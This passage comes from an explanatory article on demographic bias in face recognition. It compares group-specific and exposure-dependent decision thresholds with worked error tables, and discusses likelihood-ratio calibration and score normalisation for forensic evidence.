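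These gains did not carry over to newer recognisers. In the 2026 retest on RFW, the method left the coefficient for false matches unchanged and barely affected accuracy. The clusters may reflect lighting as well as ancestry, since embeddings contain information about both. Terhörst and colleagues did not separate the two.

Methods that need a person's group are also hard to use in practice because most photographs have no reliable group label. The race classifier in the 2020 adaptive system was right 81% of the time on a large mixed collection, and one that Geradts tried for his 2026 forensic study was right only 54% of the time. A wrong label would give a person the wrong threshold. Even correct labels may be unlawful to use, because the system would treat people differently because of their race or sex.

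### A threshold for each lighting condition

A threshold that depends on exposure does not need group labels. Wu and colleagues suggested this approach after finding that false match rates in mugshots varied with the brightness of the two photographs. The invented example below has a similar pattern. Each score distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. Non-mated scores average 0.10 for pairs of medium-brightness photographs, 0.12 for pairs of dark photographs and 0.08 for pairs with one dark and one bright photograph. Mated scores average 0.70, 0.66 and 0.60, respectively. Errors are per 100,000 pairs.

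| Pair | False matches, threshold 0.40 | Missed matches, threshold 0.40 | Threshold for equal FMR | False matches, new threshold | Missed matches, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both medium | 135 | 135 | 0.40 | 135 | 135 |
| Both dark | 256 | 466 | 0.42 | 135 | 820 |
| One dark, one bright | 69 | 2,275 | 0.38 | 135 | 1,390 |

A single threshold predictably gives dark pairs almost twice as many false matches as medium pairs. Separate thresholds remove that difference but increase missed matches for dark pairs.

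Now suppose that 10% of group A's pairs and 40% of group B's are dark, and the rest are medium. With one threshold, group A has 147 false matches and 168 missed matches, while group B has 183 false matches and 267 missed matches. With separate thresholds, both groups have 135 false matches, but missed matches rise to 204 for A and 409 for B, widening that gap from 99 to 205.

Setting the decision threshold according to exposure also cannot remove a gap between groups whose images are equally well exposed, because both groups would have the same threshold. Wu and colleagues found such a gap between African American women and Caucasian men at medium brightness.

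An owner might instead relax the threshold for poor photographs so that fewer legitimate users are rejected. In the example, reducing missed matches for the mixed pairs to 135 would require a threshold of 0.30, which would allow 1,390 false matches, about ten times the rate for medium pairs. An impostor could then increase their chance of being accepted by standing in shadow or covering the lamp.

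Thresholds that keep the false match rate (FMR) equal are safer, but someone could still try to manipulate the exposure measurement, for example by shading only the part of the face it uses. The safest rule is to raise the threshold for poor-quality images but never lower it, and to offer another photograph or a manual check to anyone who fails.

### Calibrating the strength of evidence

In court, a forensic examiner may report a likelihood ratio instead of a match decision:

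likelihood ratio = probability of the score if the images show the same person / probability of the score if they show different people

Calibration uses pairs of images whose identities are known to turn raw scores into these ratios. If images of two different people in one group tend to score higher than images of two different people in general, a single calibration for everyone will overstate the evidence against members of that group.

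Geradts measured this with artificial faces. Relative to the average group, a single calibration overstated the ratio about 2.1-fold for Indonesian faces and understated it about 2.6-fold for Northern European faces, so the two groups differed more than fivefold. In real photographs, a single calibration similarly overstated the evidence for Indian faces and understated it for White faces. The difference between the most overstated and most understated groups was 6-fold to 15-fold on BFW, depending on the recogniser, but only about twofold on the better photographs in RFW.

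Calibrating each group separately did not improve overall accuracy. It also requires the examiner to know and verify the suspect's group, and it makes ancestry part of the calculation of evidence. Geradts therefore considers it impractical.

Geradts also tried including the quality of both images in the calibration, which is the closest published test of adjusting for capture conditions. For an AdaFace recogniser on simulated security video, this reduced the overall error measure, Cllr, from 0.44 to 0.26, where 0 is perfect, but did not change the difference between groups. The quality score covered blur and compression as well as light, so the test does not isolate the effect of lighting.

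A normalisation method that needs no labels narrowed the gap. It compares each probe with 600 artificial faces of mixed ancestry and rescales the probe's scores using the 100 most similar faces. On the simulated video, the ratio of the highest group false match rate to the lowest fell from 33 to 12, and missed matches fell from 53% to 30%. On real photographs degraded to security camera quality, the ratio fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3.

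The same method was unsafe when Geradts applied a calibration based on artificial faces to real surveillance images. Between 4% and 7% of pairs showing different people received a ratio above 1, which wrongly supports the claim that they show the same person. Rescaling with all 600 faces instead kept such errors to 0.5% and was almost as accurate as a calibration based on the real images. But on real photographs, it generally narrowed the gap between ancestry groups less.
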